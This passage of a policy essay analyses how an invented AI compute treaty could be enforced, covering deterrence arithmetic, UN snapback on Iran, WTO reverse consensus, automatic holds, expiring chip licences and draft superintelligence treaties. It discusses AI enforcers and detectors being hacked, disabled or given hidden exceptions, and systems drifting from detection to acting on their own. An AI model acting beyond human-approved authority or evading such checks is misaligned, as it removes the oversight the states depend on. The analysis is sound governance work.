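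One leak can set off many alerts, so comparing the 46 repaired sources with the more than 5,000 alerts understates the response. UNEP estimates that the repairs together had the same effect as taking 26 million cars off the road for a year.

The 13% figure would be the wrong estimate of *r* because UNEP sends its alerts to those who would have to repair the leak, whereas a treaty detector reports to those who would have to punish somebody else. Methane leaks are also often accidental, and ignoring an alert carries no penalty. But if a violator did expect a response only 13% of the time, a late penalty would have to be more than 9.5 times the gain to deter it. The figures are also a reason not to assume that officials will act on a report because it is accurate and arrives quickly.

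### Whether states need the threat of punishment

The deterrence condition assumes that every state is willing to cheat whenever it would benefit. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes rejected this view in *On Compliance* (1993), arguing that states mostly keep their agreements without sanctions. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests and feel obliged to keep them, and officials save effort by following a settled rule instead of reconsidering it each time. The Chayeses attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time states need to adjust. They considered sanctions hard to organise and seldom effective, so they wanted treaty bodies to focus on clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping members comply.

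The destruction of chemical weapons gives this view some support. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. The other members asked for more reporting and did not punish them. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished, and the United States finished in 2023. Neither had tried to keep its declared weapons; they were late because the work was slow and expensive. But the others could hardly have punished two permanent members of the Security Council, so the case does not show that they would have chosen patience if punishment had been possible.

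The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance is common and sanctions are rare, but pointed out that the same record would arise if states mostly signed agreements that demanded little of them. They called an agreement deep if states behave very differently than they would have without it. A deeper agreement gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold.

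The deterrence condition gives the same result. Suppose the violator would lose 3 units under the harshest late penalty the injured state can impose. If cheating gains 1 unit, people must act on 41% of confirmed violations to deter it. If a stricter agreement doubles the gain to 2 units, they must act on 82%. Once the gain exceeds about 2.4 units, even acting on every confirmed violation would not deter cheating.

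The methane figures don't fit either side's view well. Nine countries respond to every alert without any threat of punishment, and UNEP tries to increase that number by training officials and helping them interpret the data, much as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. But many leaks need only simple repairs at little or no cost, so this cooperation is shallow, and most alerts still go unanswered. If training and advice bring the worldwide response rate anywhere near 80% by 2030, that will be good evidence that lack of capacity was the main obstacle to fixing methane leaks. It will be weaker evidence about agreements that require states to give up something they want.

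If neither state plans a training run near the invented agreement's limit, neither has much to gain from breaking it, and help with faulty meters and late declarations may be enough. If the limit blocks a run that both governments badly want, the argument of Downs and his colleagues applies fully.

### Whether a machine's threat would be more credible

The case for an AI enforcer is strongest on a problem that worried Iklé. A government wants to threaten punishment before a violation, but may not want to carry out the threat afterwards, when sanctions would hurt its own companies and the forbidden model already exists. The violator can foresee this. An AI enforcer that worked as intended would still carry out the threat.

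If an enforcer acted on its own reports, *d* would be 0.9 instead of 0.81, because no investigator would reject any of the true ones. With the same penalty and a response that always came in time, a violator would have to put the chance of punishment above 28% to be deterred, compared with 31% when people confirm the reports and act in time. This difference is small, so an enforcer would deter much better only if violators were much surer that it would act than that people would.

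Nobody has built such a system, so there is no record to consult. A great power would consider whether its hackers could disable the enforcer before the violation, and whether the other states would switch it off once the penalty began to hurt them. If it gave the enforcer a 50% chance of surviving the hackers and a 50% chance of then being left on, the chance of punishment would be 25%, which is too low to deter it. At 60% each, the chance would be 36%, which is enough to deter it even though the enforcer could still be disabled or switched off.

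Wrongful penalties would make governments more likely to switch off an automated enforcer. If the enforcer acted on every flag in the worked example, its many unjust penalties would probably lead the two governments to suspend it within months, and each time they overruled it they would show a future violator that penalties could be stopped. Its designers could prevent nearly all the unjust penalties by having two people confirm each report first, but the machine would then have to wait for them, and anyone who wanted to stop a penalty could pressure those two.

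A violator may also doubt that the machine will punish it. A government can show its resolve by pointing to sanctions it has kept up for years at its own expense. Trials can show that an enforcer will impose small penalties, but nobody can demonstrate a ruinous penalty without imposing it. Each state might suspect that the other's engineers have hidden an exception in the software. If the violator wrongly doubts the threat, the machine punishes it without having deterred it, which is the worst outcome for everyone.

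People are not necessarily more credible than an AI enforcer. If a great power thinks its rival has only a 20% chance of acting on a confirmed violation, an AI enforcer with a 36% chance of acting would deter it better. The advantage of leaving enforcement to people is that the rival can raise its perceived chance of acting through preparations that a violator can observe, such as stockpiling the goods it would lose in a trade war. Its legislature can also approve sanctions before a violation occurs.

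## Responses agreed in advance

A legislature that approves sanctions before any violation has already made part of the decision, so less depends on how willing people are to act when a report arrives. States can go further and settle what happens if nobody decides at all. Four designs of this kind lie between a pure detector and an enforcer:

| Design | What triggers it | Who can stop it | What it recovers | Trust in the machine it brings back |
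|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed voting | A complaint or a confirmed finding | A body that votes to stop it | Speed, and safety from an ally's veto | None, unless the detector's report starts the clock |
| Automatic hold | The detector's report | Investigators; otherwise it ends by itself | Time to check and decide | That it accuses accurately and resists capture |
| Lapsing permission | An expiry date | Whoever renews the permission | Credibility, because inaction now hurts the violator | That it clears only compliant sites, if it approves renewals |
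| Response schedule | A finding at an agreed level of certainty | The deciding body, within agreed limits | Time spent arguing over penalties | Depends on what counts as evidence |

### Sanctions that return by default

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes, and no veto from any of the five permanent members, to impose sanctions, which is how Russia could protect Syria. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in 2015 to endorse a nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers, reversed this rule for the older UN sanctions that the deal suspended. In 2025 the mechanism, known as snapback, worked as follows:

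1. On 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all parties to the deal, notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. No court or inspectorate had to confirm the complaint first.
2. This started a 30-day clock. The old sanctions would return at the end unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto.
3. On 19 September the Council voted on such a resolution. It received only four of the nine votes it needed, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, so nobody had to use a veto.
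4. On 26 September Russia and China asked for another six months of diplomacy. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same result, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions.
5. On 27 September the sanctions returned, including an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and a freeze on assets.

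The first UN sanctions on Iran had taken 15 months from the atomic agency's finding, while these took 30 days from the complaint. The deadline may also have encouraged bargaining. On 9 September Iran signed an agreement with the agency on resuming cooperation, but France thought Iran had still not met even its minimal demands.

In March 2026, Russia argued that the three European states had lost the right to use snapback through their own violations after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Its representative told the Security Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). Iran's envoy made a similar argument in September 2026, and added that all the restrictions in Resolution 2231 had ended when it expired on 18 October 2025 (Tehran Times, *China,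 Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*).

The argument about expiry adds little, because the resolution cancels its own expiry clause once the old sanctions return. The argument about who may complain is more serious. In 2020 the United States tried to use the mechanism two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members objected. The three European states had stayed in the deal, so their claim was much stronger, but the resolution does not specify whether a party that has not fully met its own commitments may complain. An agreement with an automatic response should settle this question beforehand.

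Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct their enforcement. The sanctions committee needs a chair and a panel of experts to monitor compliance, and the Council fills these posts under its ordinary rules. Members have not agreed on a chair. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. By then the panel had formally existed for a year without any members. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions one possibility, a monitoring team outside the Council like the one that states set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on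 North Korea.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a similar problem. Under the trade rules before 1995, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the loser could block it. Under the WTO's rule, called reverse consensus, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The same rule applies when the winner asks for permission to retaliate with tariffs. But members still appoint the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, and the United States began blocking appointments in 2017 because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. Each appeal needs three judges, and the body has had fewer than three since December 2019. A state that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the body cannot hear the appeal.

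Both cases suggest that an agreement should protect appointments as well as decisions. For example, officials could stay in their posts until the states agree on successors, so that a state could not leave a post vacant by refusing to fill it.

Reversed voting would have a different effect in the invented agreement, which has only two parties. Suppose a sanction took effect after 30 days unless both states voted to stop it. The accused state could no longer veto a sanction, but the accuser could insist on one however weak the evidence. If every report from the detector started the 30 days, an unscrupulous accuser would have about 24 false alarms a year to choose from. If the 30 days started only after two investigators had confirmed a report, a wrongful case would arise about once in eight years, and the states would need to place little extra trust in the detector.

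### Holds that end by themselves

Thirty days is still too long for some violations. The states could let the machine impose a short hold as soon as it reports a violation and require people to decide whether to extend the hold.

Stock exchanges already use automatic holds. American exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if a main share index falls by 7% in a day. China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, because investors who expected a halt rushed to sell before it came. A developer that expected a hold might likewise rush its training run or keep copies of the unfinished model elsewhere.

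*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, with a person making the decision. The draft agreement would stop states from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. The head of its technical body could tighten a limit on training immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it.

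In the invented agreement, a hold could stop a suspected training run for 14 days. The detector raises 48 false alarms a year, so compliant data centres would lose 48 × 14 = 672 site-days a year, or 0.46% of the 146,000 site-days available across all 400 data centres. If each data centre had 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, the lost time would cost about $320 million a year. A joint fund could compensate the operators.

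If the hold began only after one investigator had confirmed the report, it would affect 2.4 compliant data centres a year. They would lose about 34 site-days, worth $16 million.

Checking before imposing a hold reduces the cost, but the run continues while the investigator works. In the 90-day example, a hold on the day of detection stops the run on day 20, when the violator has completed 22% of its planned training. Waiting ten days for a check raises this to 33%. Without any hold, the response comes on day 74, after 82% of the training. A hold after one ten-day check therefore achieves most of the benefit for a long training run at a twentieth of the cost, but it achieves nothing against a cyberattack that lasts three days.

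A 14-day hold alone does not give the deciding body enough time. If that body took 60 days to choose a response, the hold would delay the end of the run from day 90 to day 104, the same day the response would be complete. The design works better if the body votes on the hold separately. On day 30, after the check, it could decide whether the run should remain stopped, then take 60 days to choose the penalty while the violator gained nothing further.

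This requires investigators to finish before the hold ends. With only two teams, reports wait an average of ten days before a ten-day check begins, so many holds would lapse before anyone knew whether the report was true. A third team would cut the average time from report to result to about 13 days, though some cases would still take too long. If the states responded by lengthening the hold, compliant data centres would face longer holds because there were too few investigators.

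### The most a machine could do

The 0.46% figure applies only if the detector makes its usual number of mistakes. A hacker who took control of the detector could order holds on all 200 of one state's data centres on the same day. Letting the detector impose holds therefore makes it much more important to protect it from being taken over.

The states can limit this danger without trusting the software by having a separate device cap the number of automatic holds in force at once, for example at five per state. With honest reports, each state would have about one hold in force on average, and would need a sixth less than 0.1% of the time. A hostile detector could keep at most five of one state's 200 data centres stopped, or 2.5% of them. It could still choose the five whose stoppage would do the most harm, perhaps during an international crisis. Holds should therefore stop only training, or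 exempt sites that hospitals and armed forces depend on.

A time limit does not work for measures that people cannot undo. It limits the harm of a hold because that harm grows with the hold's length, but it cannot reverse an air strike, the publication of a state's secrets or the erasure of a model's only copy. A machine that responded to each false alarm with such a measure would do permanent harm about 48 times a year. Two human checks would reduce this to one case every eight years, but even that may be too many for an attack that could start a war.

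Some holds are also harder to reverse than they seem. An operator can restart its chips after 14 days, but by then it may have lost customers or missed a deadline. If the accused state responds by expelling inspectors, ending the hold may not bring them back. The states would have to consider these consequences as well as whether the chips can be switched on again.

### Permissions that run out

A hold requires somebody or something to stop an activity, but a permission that expires stops it if people do nothing. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described firmware, the basic software built into a device, that would disable an AI chip unless the chip had an up-to-date licence from a regulator.

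Suppose each data centre in the invented agreement needed a new licence every 30 days, signed by both states. If the detector found a forbidden run on day 20, the current licence would expire 15 days later on average, and 30 days later at most. The injured state would only have to withhold its signature. The run would then stop by day 50 even if the deciding body could not agree on anything, so hesitation, which usually favours the violator, would work against it.

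States may refuse the arrangement because each could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to renew any of its chip licences, perhaps in a dispute about something else. The threat would be unequal if one state depended more heavily on AI or could bypass the licences on chips it had made itself. An accident or a cyberattack at the licensing office could also shut down compliant data centres, so the states would want a short grace period and a second office able to issue licences.

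An expiry date removes the need to trust the detector only if people decide on the renewals. There would be 4,800 renewals a year, or about 19 every working day, and officials would be tempted to let the detector approve them. It would then refuse about 52 a year, of which 48 would be mistakes. A missed violation would also do more damage, because the violator would receive an official licence as well as escaping notice. People could check a random sample of approvals, but this would find few isolated violations, for the same reasons that random inspections find few.

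UN Security Council (2016) guidance used the opposite default for certain nuclear goods that Resolution 2231 let Iran buy. A recommended purchase counted as approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. This kept a slow or divided Council from blocking legitimate trade, but it would also have let a harmful purchase through if members did not react in time.

Two versions of the superintelligence agreement have opposite defaults. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a declared training run counts as approved if the agency does not answer within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, although states may appeal against excessive delay. Scher and colleagues instead require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either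 may refuse. This second rule guards better against dangerous training, but it lets each power block its rival's permitted work.

The website version goes further and requires the operator to switch the hardware off if the available methods do not give inspectors enough assurance. Inspectors must then keep verifying that it is off. This gives operators a strong reason to help with verification, but a shortage of good monitoring equipment could shut down a compliant data centre for months.

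### A schedule of responses

States could also agree on a ladder of responses before they know who will break the agreement. In the invented agreement, each step could depend on how likely the report is to be true:

| State of the evidence | Chance that the report is true | Response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked report | 7% | A 14-day hold on the suspected run | By itself, unless people extend it |
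| One confirmation | 59% | The hold continues and deliveries of new chips stop | After 60 days, unless the deciding body votes to continue |
| Two confirmations | 96% | Agreed trade sanctions after 30 days, unless both states vote to stop them | When inspectors confirm that the violation has ended |
| Any | Not enough by itself | Destruction of equipment or use of force | Begins only if people decide on it separately |

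A schedule of penalties agreed in advance shortens the argument over how to respond to a violation. It also lets a potential violator know the penalty beforehand, which could encourage cheating if the highest penalty is too small. The body that decides on the response could keep some power to exceed the schedule, but any power to impose a lighter penalty would weaken the threat.

Scher and colleagues offer the most detailed example for AI, but their schedule has a large gap for the two most powerful members. A state accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council approved an inspection, the state would have to grant access within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the Council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls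 "protective actions".

None of these deadlines applies to the Council's finding. The Council at first consists only of the United States and China, and its decisions require consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Each may also veto decisions by the technical body, apparently including an order to pause its own training run. The website version avoids this problem with a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority and gives no state a veto. That would be better for enforcement, but the United States and China may be much less willing to join on those terms.

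When the Council cannot act, the draft lets a state with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence take protective actions, from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and air strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, though in an emergency the state may skip earlier steps such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons as soon as security permits, name its targets and stop when the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

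That promise is meant to make the threat more credible by reducing the punisher's risk. A great power seems unlikely to keep it after an attack on its territory. The Council can review an action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding that its own action was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable measured in hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling. They acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from protecting itself as it sees fit. They explicitly permit such actions because they consider the threat of them core to the agreement's effectiveness, and think the threat deters better when the incentives are clear. Explicit permission also lets them set conditions that may limit abuse. These conditions are useful, but written permission could also make an attack easier to justify.

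The draft gives no machine authority over these measures, but two provisions could make a machine's report very influential. One requires states to assume that any unauthorised training run above the limit is meant to produce superintelligence. A detector that measures only the size of a run could therefore provide much of the justification for an attack. The other allows action against a state that "imminently intends" to start such work, which might lead a government to rely on a detector's forecast. Nobody can check a forecast the way they can check a record of past conduct. The draft would be safer if it required the attacking state to show evidence that others could check, and excluded forecasts as grounds for force.

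### The pressure to let the machine act

An agreement that begins with an AI that only detects violations may not keep it that way. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which only give people information or advice tend to lose out to systems that act. Requiring a person to approve each step makes a system slower and more expensive. An AI that can act may also become better at understanding the world, because it can choose what data to collect and how to use its computing time. Despite the essay's title, the argument relies on people preferring whichever system gets better results, not on machines wanting anything.

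Both reasons apply to detectors. After a missed violation, engineers could plausibly claim that the detector would have found it if it could have queried another meter. After a late response, officials could claim that an automatic hold would have stopped the run. Either change might be sensible on its own, but together they would produce a system that chooses what to investigate and acts on the results.

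The argument from speed is weaker where politics causes the delay. A faster machine would not have persuaded Russia and China to accept sanctions on Iran. Branwen's argument also works best when each user chooses its own system. In a joint system, each state has a strong reason to refuse a machine that could act against that state's data centres. Drift from detection to enforcement is therefore more likely in a detector that a state runs alone, because the state could connect it to its own cyber weapons or trade restrictions without asking anyone.

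Rivalry would add to this pressure. If one state can respond within an hour and the other needs 54 days, the slower state may fear that it will always be the one to suffer from mistakes, and so automate its own response. A false alarm in one system could then trigger a hold, and the other system could respond to that hold as a hostile act before anyone had checked the original report. Both governments might have preferred the slower arrangement, but neither could be sure that the other had kept it.

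The change could also come in small steps, turning a temporary precaution into a severe punishment that no person had chosen. A 14-day hold reduces the capacity of compliant data centres by 0.46%. If the states extended it to 90 days because investigators were busy, the loss would be 3%, and if it lasted a year, the loss would be 12%.

Physical barriers would help prevent this in a joint system. The detector could send its report to a separate switch, simple enough for engineers from both states to inspect, that can cut power to a run but restores it after 14 days. The detector could not reset the timer, and the switch would not allow a second automatic hold at the same site until a person from each state had approved it. Such barriers cannot show what a government has connected to its own national detector, so the other state would have to rely on intelligence and whistleblowers to learn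 of a secret link to a cyber weapon.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees, so two frightened governments could quickly give a machine new powers. Amendments to the website version generally need every party's acceptance, which better protects the boundary between detection and enforcement but makes it harder to correct a limit that technical progress has made outdated. An agreement could use a quick procedure for adjusting compute limits and a slow one, including ratification by legislatures, for anything that lets a machine do more.

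The states could also make the machine's power to impose holds expire every year unless both voted to renew it. Before the vote, they would review how many holds investigators had upheld, how many had lapsed without being checked, and what harm the mistakes had done. If they could not agree, the machine would go back to only detecting violations.
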